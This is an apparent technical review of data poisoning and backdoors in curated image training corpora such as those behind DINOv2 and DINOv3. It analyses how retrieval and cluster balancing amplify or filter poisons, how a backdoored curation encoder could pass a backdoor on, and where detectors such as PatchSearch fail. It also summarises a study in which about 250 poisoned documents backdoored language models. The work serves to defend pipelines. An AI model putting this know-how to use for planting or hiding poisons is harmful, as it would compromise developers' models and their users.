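The added classifier used 10,000 clean images to learn to recognise poisons. Without this classifier, 56.2 percent of the poisons survived. Assuming the filter discarded the full 10 percent of the data, the amplification factor was about 0.62. The backdoor still worked almost as well as before, so a factor below 1 does not mean that a corpus is safe.

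### Which encoder selected which corpus

The curation encoders are all vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and process them together. In the name ViT-H/16, H stands for "huge" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. The L in ViT-L stands for "large", which is a smaller model size than "huge".

| Corpus | Curation encoder | Data behind the curation encoder |
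|---|---|---|
| LVD-142M, for DINOv2 | ViT-H/16 | ImageNet-22k |
| 100M-image corpus | ViT-L | ImageNet-1k |
| LVD-1689M, for DINOv3 | DINOv2 | LVD-142M |

For the first two corpora, the curation encoder had learned only from ImageNet, so web poisons could not have affected it unless they were also in ImageNet. The curation encoder for DINOv3's corpus was DINOv2, which learned from LVD-142M. About 88 percent of the entries in LVD-142M are images retrieved from the web, so web poisons could have affected this encoder.

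An encoder trained on ImageNet selected the web images that trained DINOv2, and DINOv2 then grouped about 17 billion Instagram images into 200 million leaf clusters for DINOv3. If a poison from the first web pool changed how DINOv2 embeds certain images, it could also affect which images DINOv3 learned from. If DINOv3 were then used to curate the next corpus, the poison could affect that selection too.

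Siméoni and colleagues name DINOv2 as the encoder for the clustered part of their data. For the retrieved part, they describe a procedure similar to DINOv2's but don't name an encoder. If they used DINOv2 for both, an error in its embeddings could affect both parts.

Changing the encoder can change the corpus a great deal. When Vo and colleagues replaced their ImageNet-trained embeddings with ones from an encoder trained on the raw web pool, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 66.4 to 39.6 percent, below the 46.9 percent they got by training on the raw pool without selection. The same kind of selection can therefore help or harm the trained model, depending on which encoder produces the embeddings. The experiment did not involve poisons, and it does not show which images changed.

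This result is partly reassuring for a curator, because the encoder trained on unselected web images, which would have been the most exposed to poisons, was also the worse choice for accuracy. But the comparison provides little evidence about DINOv2, because its web images had been selected by retrieval.

### If the curation encoder has a backdoor

A backdoored curation encoder would leave most of the selection unchanged, but it would embed images containing the trigger near the attacker's target category, whatever those images showed.

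*BackdoorIDS* describes how strongly a trigger can control an embedding. The method covers an image with blank patches, one at a time, and records the embedding after each step. A clean image's embedding changes gradually. In a backdoored encoder, a triggered image's embedding hardly changes at first, because it depends almost entirely on the trigger. Once the patches cover enough of the trigger, the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the rest of the image.

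Retrieval could strongly favour such images. Suppose the target category is foxes, and fox photographs have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. If the backdoor moves triggered images to the average direction of the fox photographs, their similarity to each fox seed is √0.5, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a typical clean fox photograph. Only the clean photographs closest to each seed would rank ahead of the triggered images.

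The triggered images would then be hubs. In an extreme case, the same 32 images could fill all 41,000 places for an average ImageNet-1k class. If the developer removed repeats, only those 32 would remain.

A backdoored curation encoder would place triggered images in or near the target category's clusters. If the pool for the 100M-image corpus contained 1,000 triggered images of bedrooms and buildings, a clean encoder that ignored the trigger would scatter them among other such scenes, and cluster balancing would keep about 17. If a backdoored encoder moved them all to a top-level cluster of no more than 10,000 images, cluster balancing would keep all 1,000, because drawing 100 million images from 10,000 top-level clusters requires a quota of at least 10,000 per cluster.

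More triggered images in the corpus would not necessarily give the next encoder the backdoor, since a trigger on random subjects had little effect in tests by Saha and colleagues. Poisons that show both the trigger and the target category are more worrying, because a backdoored curation encoder would also place these near the category's average and so might favour the images that could pass the backdoor on.

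This could happen only if the new pool also contained images with the same trigger. DINOv2's pool came from public web pages and DINOv3's from Instagram, so poisons in the first were not automatically in the second. Someone would have had to post them in both places, or other people would have had to share them on Instagram.

These consequences are all inferences from the selection rules. *The Platonic Defense* and *DEFUSE* study encoders that researchers backdoored on purpose, but neither paper uses such an encoder to select a corpus or reports a real pipeline whose curation encoder had a backdoor.

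A second encoder can reveal the problem only if it does not share the backdoor. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this with four reference encoders, some of which they also attacked.

| References the attack reached | Triggered images in the correct class | Triggered images in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
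| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The defence worked well with a compromised DINOv2 but poorly with a compromised SigLIP 2, so it matters which references are compromised as well as how many. Encoders trained on the same web images might also pick up the same backdoor. A reference trained on a separate, checked dataset would be less exposed to this risk.

*BackdoorIDS* needs no second encoder, but it takes a lot of compute. It divides an image into 256 patches and uses the first three quarters of the masking steps, which requires about 192 embeddings per image. A pool of 744 million images would require about 143 billion. A curator could realistically run it only on a sample, which might contain no triggered images.

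## What the trained encoder sees: combined selection, repeated views, and number against share

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues applied each of the two selection rules to the same Instagram pool and trained on the combined results, which gives a poison two ways into the corpus. The effect of a poison that gets in may also depend on how often the encoder sees it. Training can go through a small corpus many times, but may go through a large pool only once or twice.

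### DINOv3's three sources of data

The largest source is the clustered part. The software sorts the pool into 200 million leaf clusters, then groups these into 8 million, 800,000, 100,000 and 25,000 clusters. Balanced sampling takes 1,689 million images from this tree, an average of about 67,600 per top-level cluster, while the average top-level cluster holds 680,000. The quota per top-level cluster must be at least 67,600, so any top-level cluster with fewer images enters the corpus whole.

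Seed-set retrieval from the same pool supplies another part. The rest comes from public datasets used as they are, including ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and Mapillary Street-level Sequences, a collection of street photographs.

Each training step randomly uses either a batch of only ImageNet-1k images or a batch that mixes all the other data. The ImageNet-1k batches make up 10 percent of training. Siméoni and colleagues took the idea from earlier work, which found that batches drawn entirely from a small, high-quality dataset can help.

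In their comparison of training data, they trained each encoder for 200,000 steps, a fifth as many as in the main run. The scores on tests other than species recognition were as follows.

| Training data | ImageNet-1k, nearest neighbours | ImageNet-1k, linear classifier | ObjectNet | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 85.2 |
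| Retrieval | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 82.7 |
| Full mix | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 85.9 |

Clustering did better than retrieval on landmarks and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions. Retrieval did better on ImageNet and on recognising species. The full mix scored highest on every test, though it also contains ImageNet-1k, which probably explains some of its lead on ImageNet. Developers therefore have a good reason to combine the methods, and a curator who dropped one of them to keep poisons out would lose accuracy.

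### Adding selections together and running them in a chain

When a developer combines two selections, an image enters the corpus if either rule keeps it. Retrieval picks images near seeds, and balancing keeps a larger share of images in sparse regions, so each can admit images that the other rejects. Balancing may thin out a crowded cluster of fox photographs, but retrieval can still pick a poisoned one that ranks high for a fox seed. Retrieval will probably miss an odd picture far from every seed, but the picture may sit in a small cluster that balancing keeps whole. The images most likely to be left out show a very common subject and rank behind many others for every seed.

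Other pipelines run their steps in sequence, so an image has to pass all of them. *IronViT*, for example, prunes each cluster and then samples from what remains.

Suppose retrieval alone would keep 40 percent of a set of poisons and balancing alone would keep 10 percent. If the two outcomes are independent, the survival rates are

added together: 1 − (0.60 × 0.90) = 0.46

in a chain: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

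Of 1,000 poisons, 460 survive in the first case and 40 in the second.

The two rules are probably not independent, because both work on embeddings of the same images. Isolated poisons tend to fail retrieval and pass balancing, so few of them would pass both. Poisons on an uncommon subject with many seeds, such as gas masks, may well pass both. With these two rates, the overlap can range from 0 to 10 percent of the poisons. The survival rate is between 40 and 50 percent if the developer combines the two selections, and between 0 and 10 percent if the developer chains the rules.

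The second step of a chain also works on a different pool from the first. If retrieval removes most of the clean pictures around a group of poisons, their cluster shrinks, and balancing may then keep the whole cluster. A curator who measured survival by balancing the full pool would get a rate that is too low for such a chain.

A chain of rules lets through fewer poisons but also fewer clean images. Suppose each rule alone keeps 10 percent of the whole pool, and the overlaps are again those expected by chance.

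| Selection | Pool images kept | Poisons kept, out of 1,000 | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 10% | 400 | 4.0 |
| Balancing alone | 10% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Both, added together | 19% | 460 | 2.4 |
| Both, in a chain | 1% | 40 | 4.0 |

The chain leaves less than a tenth as many poisons as adding the selections together, but they make up a larger share of its corpus. Which corpus is safer depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisons or a certain share.

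### How often the encoder sees each image

Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 for 625,000 steps with 3,072 images per step, or 1.92 billion draws in total. If the software draws every entry equally often, it draws each of the corpus's 142 million entries about 13.5 times, and an image that fills two entries about 27 times. The same number of draws from the pool of 744 million images would show each image about 2.6 times.

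The table follows 1,000 poisons from the pool through training. It includes a random sample the same size as the corpus, which changes the number of poisons but not their expected share.

| Training data | Distinct poisons | Views of each | Views of poisons in total | Share of all views, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 2.6 | 2,580 | 1.3 |
| Random sample of 142 million | 191 | 13.5 | 2,580 | 1.3 |
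| Selected corpus, all poisons survive | 1,000 | 13.5 | 13,500 | 7.0 |
| Selected corpus, 10% survive | 100 | 13.5 | 1,350 | 0.7 |

If all the poisons survive, the encoder sees poisons 5.2 times as often as it would without selection. If 10 percent survive, it sees them about half as often. For a fixed number of training steps, the amplification factor is therefore also the factor by which selection multiplies the total number of poison views. Selection lowers the number of distinct poisons, but the encoder sees each survivor more often because the corpus is smaller.

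This depends on the developer fixing the number of training steps. If the developer instead fixed the number of passes through the data, training on a smaller corpus would take less time, and selection could not add any views. Oquab and colleagues fixed the number of steps when they compared sources of training data.

Fu and colleagues trained LingBot-Vision for 500,000 steps of 3,072 images, or about 1.54 billion draws, so each of the 161 million images in their corpus comes up about 9.6 times. The same number of draws, without repeats, from their full pool of 2 billion images would have left about 23 percent of the pool unseen. With a pool that large, selection affects whether the encoder sees some images at all, as well as how often it sees them.

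DINOv3's schedule is less even. Its main run has a million steps of 4,096 images, or 4.1 billion draws. The ImageNet-1k batches account for 410 million of these, so each ImageNet-1k image is drawn about 320 times in these batches alone. The other 3.69 billion draws are spread over at least the 1.689 billion clustered images, so each image is seen at most 2.2 times on average.

That average could hide a large difference between clustered and retrieved images. Siméoni and colleagues do not give the mixing ratios or the size of the retrieved part. Suppose the retrieved part has 170 million images, and the retrieved and clustered parts each fill half of the mixed batches. Each retrieved image then comes up about 11 times and each clustered image about 1.1 times, so one retrieved poison would get as many views as ten clustered ones. A curator who knows only the total number of surviving poisons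 would not know how often the encoder sees them.

Repeated views of an image differ because DINOv3's training cuts two large and eight small crops from it each time it is drawn. This matters for marked photographs because Saha and colleagues found that their attack did not work when the mark was visible in only one of the two crops being compared. Suppose both crops contain a small mark in one draw out of five. After 2.6 draws, about 44 percent of the poisons would have produced such a pair at least once. After 13.5 draws, about 95 percent would have. Poisons that would have had no effect in a single view can therefore take effect through repetition.

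### Number, views and share

Selection without repetition can only hinder an attack that needs a fixed number of distinct poisons, but selection can help an attack that needs a certain share of the data or of the training views.

If an attack needs 250 distinct poisons, however often the encoder sees each, it would work with the whole pool, which contains the 1,000 poisons above. It would fail with the random sample, which contains only 191, and with any selected corpus that kept fewer than 250. If the attack instead needs 5,000 views of poisons, however few images supply them, it would fail with the whole pool but work with a selected corpus that kept at least 371 of the 1,000. Selection could therefore make this second attack succeed while removing up to 62 percent of the poisons.

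Whether a poisoning attack requires a certain number of poison views or a certain share matters when the length of training changes. Training for twice as many steps on the same corpus doubles the number of poison views but leaves their share the same.

Researchers use different units to describe what an attacker can do. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoned captions, assumes a number of poisons, typically between 1 and 10,000. Chen, Gui and colleagues, who studied image-only training, give a share of up to 0.5 percent as an example. In LVD-142M, a 0.5 percent share would be 71 times as many poisons as 10,000.

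### 250 documents in language models

The clearest evidence that the number of poisons matters more than their share of the data comes from text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on amounts of text proportional to model size. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. For the two smaller models, they also halved and doubled the amount of text to vary the data without changing the model. With three runs per combination, they trained 72 models.

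The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, with the rise exceeding 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so their share fell about twentyfold with little change in the result.

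A second experiment continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was to switch from English to German. The share of poisons ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had trained on. The same was true of fine-tuning a model that had already learned to follow instructions, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

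The way the poisons were spread made some difference, as the model needed more of them when many were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may need a certain number of training steps that contain poisons, but leave this for further study. Training on clean data afterwards slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisons had been mixed in. Batches with many poisons would be rare for the 1,000 in DINOv2's corpus, because even if all of them survived, only about one step in 46 would contain a poison.

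The result is strong evidence that these backdoors do not require a fixed share of the training data, but it is much weaker evidence about repetition. The models trained from scratch apparently went through their text once, so 250 poisoned documents also meant 250 views. The experiment therefore does not show whether 25 documents shown ten times each would have worked as well. Selection makes this kind of trade in an image corpus, leaving fewer distinct poisons but repeating each one more often.

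The figure of 250 should not be applied to image encoders. A language model learns to predict the next word, and each poisoned document shows it what to produce after the trigger. An image-only encoder has to link a mark to a category without being shown what to output, and the link has an effect only after someone builds a classifier on the embeddings. Souly and colleagues also studied a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

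### What the image experiments add

Carlini and Terzis ran the closest experiment with images, using models that learn from captions. They kept the number of poisons at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million captioned images, so the poisons' share fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent. The backdoor's strength, measured by how much more similar two images became when both carried the trigger, stayed about the same. With only 75 poisons, the backdoor kept its strength in datasets of up to a million images but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The share therefore seems to matter little when there are plenty of poisons, and more when there are barely enough.

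Every model in this experiment made 30 passes through its data. The 300 poisons therefore supplied 9,000 views regardless of dataset size, though larger datasets took more training steps. The result is evidence against the attack needing a fixed share of the dataset, but it is equally consistent with the attack needing a certain number of poisons or a certain number of views. If it needs a certain number of views, selection could still help an attack on an encoder that trains for a fixed number of steps.

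Their attacks on single images fit less well with the view that success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share. Three poisons among 3 million images succeeded 40 percent of the time, while 15 among 15 million succeeded 20 percent. On that view, 15 poisons should have done better than three. But the two datasets had different contents, so the comparison is rough.

Larger models were also easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis never succeeded with 1 million parameters, sometimes succeeded with 5 million, and consistently succeeded with 30 million. DINOv2's largest encoder has 1.1 billion parameters and DINOv3's has 6.7 billion. If the trend continues at that scale and holds for encoders trained without captions, large encoders would be easier to backdoor than the small ones researchers usually test.

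Other experiments vary the number of poisons in a dataset of fixed size, so their share changes too, but the results still show where extra poisons make a difference. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), which also used about 3 million captioned images, an increase from 75 to 1,500 poisons raised the success rate only from 95.26 to 99.26 percent. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a model that answers questions about images succeeded between 37 and 99 percent of the time with 10 percent poisons, and never with 0.1 percent. A fivefold amplification would hardly matter to an attack that already works almost every time, but it could make an attack succeed if it otherwise had slightly too few poisons to work.

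For training on images alone, *PoisonedEncoder* allows a rough comparison of different numbers of poisons at a constant share of 1 percent. Its attack on a face mask classifier succeeded in 90 percent of trials with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, in all trials with 1,000 poisons in Tiny-ImageNet, and in 70 percent of trials with the full ImageNet dataset. One percent of ImageNet would be about 13,000 poisons if the dataset was ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million images. The far larger number of poisons in ImageNet did not raise the success rate, as one would expect if the share mattered rather than the number. But each figure comes from only ten trials, the images differed between datasets, and success may already have levelled off at 500 poisons.

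The same study found that attacking three classifiers at once worked about as well as attacking one if each attack had its own 1 percent of poisons. Splitting a total of 1 percent among the three attacks lowered the success rate. Poisons aimed at one target therefore cannot fully replace poisons aimed at another, so a curator should count the surviving poisons separately for each suspected target.

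The poisons' share of their own category may also matter. Saha and colleagues marked half of the pictures of their target category, which gave them 650 poisons. Among 41,000 retrieved pictures of an ImageNet-1k class, 650 poisons would make up 1.6 percent. Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder links the mark to the category because the mark appears only in pictures of that category. Clean pictures of the category would not break that link, so the lower share might weaken the attack only slightly. But Dai and colleagues blamed clean pictures of the target category for the failure of some composites, so the effect of the share may differ between kinds of poison.

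Tests of image backdoors still use small datasets. *DEFUSE* uses 650 poisons in ImageNet-100 for its image-only encoders and 500 poisons among 50,000 captioned images for its other encoders. In LVD-142M, 650 poisons would be 4.6 per million entries, about a thousandth of their share in ImageNet-100. None of these image-only experiments tests whether 650 poisons would still work in a dataset that large.

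## How to test a pipeline and change what it lets through

A curator can find out how many planted images a selection keeps without training an encoder on them, because selection needs only embeddings. Zhou and colleagues note that most poisoning studies judge an attack by how the finished encoder performs on later tasks, which shows little about how poisons change clusters. In a survival test, which measures selection directly, the curator adds harmless marked images to a private copy of the pool, runs the selection, and records which of them remain.

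Wahdany and colleagues also recorded selection in place of training, because training a large model for every experiment would have cost too much.

### Setting up the test

The test images should never leave the curator's own machines, because posting them online would put them into other developers' crawls. Each image needs an identifier that stays with it through every step, so the curator can trace it and delete it before training the real encoder.

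Ordinary photographs with a simple mark, such as a small coloured square, are enough to test a pipeline. They should come from outside the seed sets, because a marked copy of a seed would match its original unusually well. Each photograph needs three versions: one with the mark, one without it, and one with a harmless change such as a thin grey border. The unmarked version shows how the selection treats the subject, and the bordered version shows how it treats edited pictures in general. If the marked and bordered versions survive equally often, and both less often than the unmarked one, the curation encoder is probably reacting to editing in general rather than to the mark itself.

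The three versions of a photograph cannot go into the same run, because near-copy removal would link them and keep only one. The curator can run the selection once per version, or run it once with each photograph randomly assigned to one of the three versions.

Some test images should lie near seeds, both in categories that are common on the web and in rare ones, and others should lie far from every seed. A third set should form separate groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, for example rendered views of a different invented object for each group. These sizes suit the tree that Vo and colleagues built for 743 million images, where clusters average 74 images at the lowest level and about 1,500, 15,000 and 74,000 at the levels above.

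The curator counts how many poisoned images remain after each filter, each pass of near-copy removal, each retrieval rule and each level of balancing. The curator also does this for a random sample of ordinary pool images to get a baseline survival rate.

It also helps to record how close each image came to being kept or dropped. Under the neighbour rule with k = 32, images at ranks 33 and 3,300 are both dropped, but only the first would be kept if k rose slightly. Under balancing, an image in a leaf of 74 with a quota of 10 has a 13.5 percent chance of being kept, whether or not a particular draw picks it. Averaging these chances over all test images removes the randomness of the draw from the result.

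### How precise the result is

If n test images survive independently, each with probability r, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(r(1 − r)/n)

With 1,000 images and a true rate of 13.5 percent, the average for the 100M-image corpus, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The measured rate will usually fall between 11.4 and 15.6 percent, and the estimated amplification factor between about 0.85 and 1.15.

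If none of 1,000 test poisons survives the pipeline, the true survival rate could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no survivors is 0.997 to the power 1,000, or about 5 percent. The pipeline would then let through about 300 of every 100,000 poisons.

Comparing marked and unmarked versions of the same photographs measures the mark's effect more precisely than comparing different photographs. Suppose 135 of 1,000 unmarked photographs survive and 95 of 1,000 marked ones do, a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 1.4 points if the two sets contain different photographs. It falls to 0.7 points if they contain the same photographs and 90 of them survive in both versions.

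These formulas fail for images that share a cluster. A thousand test images in one cluster can give a very good estimate of that cluster's survival rate, but they reveal almost nothing about other clusters, which have different sizes and quotas. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if images in the same group survive independently and 1 if the whole group always survives or drops out together. With groups of m images, n images are worth only

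n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 images in ten groups of 100, again with a true rate of 13.5 percent.

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 0.05 | 168 | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10.8 points |

Adding images to each group helps little when ρ is high, so the curator needs more groups, in different parts of the embedding space. If five groups of 10,000 images all disappear, the true survival rate for such groups could still be as high as 45 percent. With 20 groups, that upper limit falls to about 14 percent.

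Wahdany and colleagues repeated their selection with 256 random subsets of the seed images, with each seed in half of the subsets. A curator can also do this on a smaller scale to see whether a test image's survival depends on one or two seeds.

### What a smaller pool can show

Vo and colleagues have published their cluster-balancing code, so a curator doesn't have to write it. A pool of 7.4 million images, 1 percent of theirs, is enough to check whether near-copy removal links the test images, whether the curation encoder groups marked images together, and whether the software applies quotas as documented.

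Survival rates from a smaller pool carry over less well to the full one. A natural subject with 1,000 pictures in the full pool has only about ten in the sample, so inserted groups compete with smaller natural groups. The test also can't match both an inserted group's size relative to a leaf and its share of the pool. A group of 100 images keeps its size relative to a leaf, but it makes up as large a share of the smaller pool as 10,000 images would of the full one.

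Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues found that when the cluster tree had fewer top-level clusters, the mix of tissues in a subset of their microscope pictures approached that of the full data more slowly as the subset grew. A small test should therefore keep the full pipeline's ratio of pool to corpus and its average cluster sizes, and the curator should repeat the test with at least one other tree.

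The neighbour rule is the hardest to scale up from a small sample. In a 1 percent sample, a seed's 32nd neighbour would be at about rank 3,200 in the full pool, so far too many test images would survive. But the curator can test this rule on the full pool with little computation if they have stored, for each seed, its similarity to the last image on its list. A test image survives if its similarity to at least one seed exceeds the value stored for that seed. For 1,000 test images and DINOv2's 17 million large-set seeds, this takes 17 billion comparisons, a small job for one graphics processor. The shortcut treats test images one at a time, so it misses competition among them for places on the lists.

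### How the test can mislead

Suppose the curator makes 1,000 test images by editing 20 photographs. Near-copy removal might leave 20 of them, and the curator could mistake the overall survival rate of 2 percent for strong filtering by the selection rule. Counting the remaining test images after each step would reveal the mistake. The curator can also measure the selection rule's effect separately by inserting a second set of test images after near-copy removal.

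Inserting test images also changes what the test measures. If 100 of them are near one seed with 32 places, at most 32 can survive through that seed. Under balancing, a large inserted group can pull centroids away from clean images. The curator could prevent this by keeping the old centroids and assigning each test image to the nearest one, but then the group can never form its own cluster. If 100 test images join a leaf of 74 images with a quota of 10, about six survive. If k-means runs again and gives them their own leaf with the same quota, ten survive, and in a branch with spare places all 100 could. Running both versions shows how much survival depends on the new cluster.

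To find out whether a backdoor would work, the curator has to train an encoder on a selected test corpus, with the mark on pictures of a single category, and keep the encoder private. Counting the poisons that survive selection is not enough. In the *DEFUSE* test described earlier, a filter removed 44 percent of the poisons and the backdoor still worked almost as well. In Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, one training run on about 2.3 million captioned images took roughly 100 GPU-hours on A100s. A small run like this is affordable, but the curator should not be reassured if it produces only a weak backdoor.

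In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained three encoders on ImageNet-100 with 0.5 percent of the images poisoned. Depending on the network and training method, 14, 35 or 42 percent of marked images were wrongly put in the target class.

### Settings a curator can change

Developers have measured how some settings affect accuracy, but for most settings, the effects on poisons are inferred from the published rules.

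| Setting | Expected effect on poisons | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller k in retrieval | Fewer survive, except those nearest to seeds | Smaller corpus | Arithmetic |
| Dropping repeated retrievals | Each poison fills at most one place | Probably small | Arithmetic |
| Fewer levels of clustering | Small groups gain less share | Lower accuracy | Accuracy measured |
| Random choice within leaves | Tight groups near a leaf's centre lose their advantage | None found | Accuracy measured |
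| Limit per web source | One site cannot fill a cluster's quota | Fewer images from large photo sites | Inference |
| Review of small single-source clusters | Reviewers can remove visible poisons | Staff time | Inference |
| Retrieval and balancing in sequence | Fewer survive, though their share can rise | Loss of unusual images | Arithmetic |

If Oquab and colleagues had retrieved the 4 nearest images to each ImageNet-1k seed (k = 4) instead of 32, LVD-142M would have had 106 million entries. If 1,000 marked fox photographs ranked no differently from a million clean ones, that seed set would have retrieved about 5 of them instead of 41. But if all 1,000 ranked among the four nearest images to some seed, all would still be retrieved, and their share would be a third higher because the corpus is smaller. How much accuracy the model would lose with the smaller k is unknown.

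Dropping repeats is easier to recommend because it needs only a list of identifiers, and Fu and colleagues already do it. The curator should leave the freed places empty or fill them evenly across seeds, since filling them all from a few long lists would favour the subjects on those lists.

Vo and colleagues measured what each level of clustering adds. The table covers the same three tests as the earlier comparison of ways to choose images from a leaf.

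| Training data | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2021 | Oxford landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 46.9 | 73.8 | 14.3 |
| One level (plain k-means) | 58.0 | 77.7 | 16.3 |
| Two levels | 65.4 | 80.8 | 24.7 |
| Three levels | 64.7 | 82.3 | 29.7 |
| Four levels | 66.4 | 82.3 | 32.1 |

Fewer levels should leave small groups closer to their original share. A curator worried about such groups could stop at two levels and lose 1 to 1.5 points on the first two tests, though landmark recognition would get worse. The survival test could show whether two levels amplify poisons less than four do. Doubling the number of top-level clusters to 20,000, along with adding clusters at the lower levels, barely changed average accuracy, so that variation is also worth including in the test.

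A limit per web source works best inside each cluster. Suppose ten poisons from one site fill a leaf whose images would all survive, and the curator allows two images per site per leaf. Two poisons then survive, and in the 100M-image corpus their amplification factor falls from 7.4 to 1.5. A single limit for the whole pool would be cruder, because large photo-sharing sites legitimately supply millions of pictures. For those sites, and for DINOv3's Instagram pool, a limit per account is better than a limit per site. Vo and colleagues describe no limit per domain. Limits per source do little against poisons spread over many sites. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that attackers can buy expired domains that datasets still link to, so a site's good record doesn't guarantee that its images are safe.

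Running retrieval and balancing in sequence would probably lose some of the benefit of balancing, unless the developer chose seed sets that cover more subjects, because the sequence drops every image that retrieval rejects. Vo and colleagues compared their balanced corpus with 100 million images retrieved as neighbours of ImageNet-1k. The encoder trained on the balanced corpus scored 85.5 percent on iNaturalist 2021, compared with 82.4 percent for the one trained on retrieved images. On Paris landmarks, the scores were 79.5 and 65.7. They did not test the two methods in sequence.

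### Activation clustering

Defenders have long treated small, separate groups as a sign of poisoning. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on suspect data, then used k-means to split each labelled class in two based on the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer. Clean classes split into parts of similar size, 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15 percent poisons typically split 85 to 15, with nearly all the poisons in the smaller part. The method separated poisons from clean images almost perfectly on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

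Those poisons were images of one class labelled as another, such as stop signs labelled as speed limits. The network still detected the features of a stop sign, so the poisons were distinguishable from real speed limit signs. Poisons for image-only training usually show the target category itself, so this difference disappears. The pool also has no labels, and Tejankar and colleagues conclude that the method cannot be applied without them.

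*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) supplied the labels and tried it anyway, on an encoder trained with poisons that carried a faint pattern. The target class looked less suspicious than some clean classes. In one encoder trained on CIFAR-100, about 31 percent of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisons, and roughly as many were other clean images of that class. The paper attributes this to image-only training having to learn the subject and the trigger together, which places the poisons among the clean images they resemble.

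The method also raises false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed its suspicion score for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained backdoor samples. The scores for the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets had the highest scores.

### PatchSearch

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch for unlabeled data. It trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters. For a few images per cluster, it finds the small region that most affects the cluster assignment, pastes that region onto other images, and counts how many of them move to the source image's cluster. If the region contains a trigger, many do. PatchSearch repeats this for several rounds, concentrating on the most suspicious clusters, then trains a classifier on the 20 regions that moved the most images and removes every image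 the classifier flags.

It worked very well on photographs marked with a visible square. Chen, Gui and colleagues later tried it on their Noisy Alignment composites. All the results below are for ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 images.

| Poisons | Training method | Poisons found | Images removed | Share of removed images that were poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked photographs, 0.5% | BYOL | 98.0% | 1,115 | 58.8% |
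| Marked photographs, 0.5% | MoCo v3 | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% |
| Marked photographs, 1% | MoCo v3 | 99.0% | 2,368 | 59.5% |
| Composites | MoCo | 46.3% | 38,710 | 0.8% |
| Composites | SimSiam | 49.1% | 28,666 | 1.2% |

In the fourth row, PatchSearch removed 30 percent of the dataset and found 46 percent of the poisons, only about one and a half times as many as removing the same number of images at random would find. The backdoor still succeeded 61 percent of the time in that row and 77 percent of the time in the fifth. Tejankar and colleagues had warned that PatchSearch assumes the patch is smaller than the objects of interest.

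PatchSearch also needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor. When the attack on one small network was too weak for the search to detect, Tejankar and colleagues searched with a different network that was easier to attack. For a web corpus, this requires training at least one extra encoder before the final one. On a dataset with no poisons, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5 percent, with little loss of accuracy. At that rate, it would remove about 37 million clean images from a pool of 743 million.

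### Rare concepts look like poisons

Cluster balancing was designed to keep the kind of group that these detectors flag. Ten photographs of a rare musical instrument and ten poisoned images with a strong mark can form clusters of the same size and tightness, equally far from everything else. A rule that uses only embeddings then has no basis for keeping one group and dropping the other.

Huang and colleagues tested the opposite policy of removing isolated images. They trained a model on captioned images with few poisons, drew random batches of 1,024 and measured how far each image lay from its 16 nearest neighbours in the batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, a batch rarely contains two poisons, so a poison's neighbours are clean and far away. With one type of network, a random poison scored as more isolated than a random clean image more than 98 percent of the time for most triggers.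 With a vision transformer, the figure fell to about 70 percent for poisons whose captions matched their pictures. These poisons are the closest to image-only poisons, but the attack that used them rarely worked.

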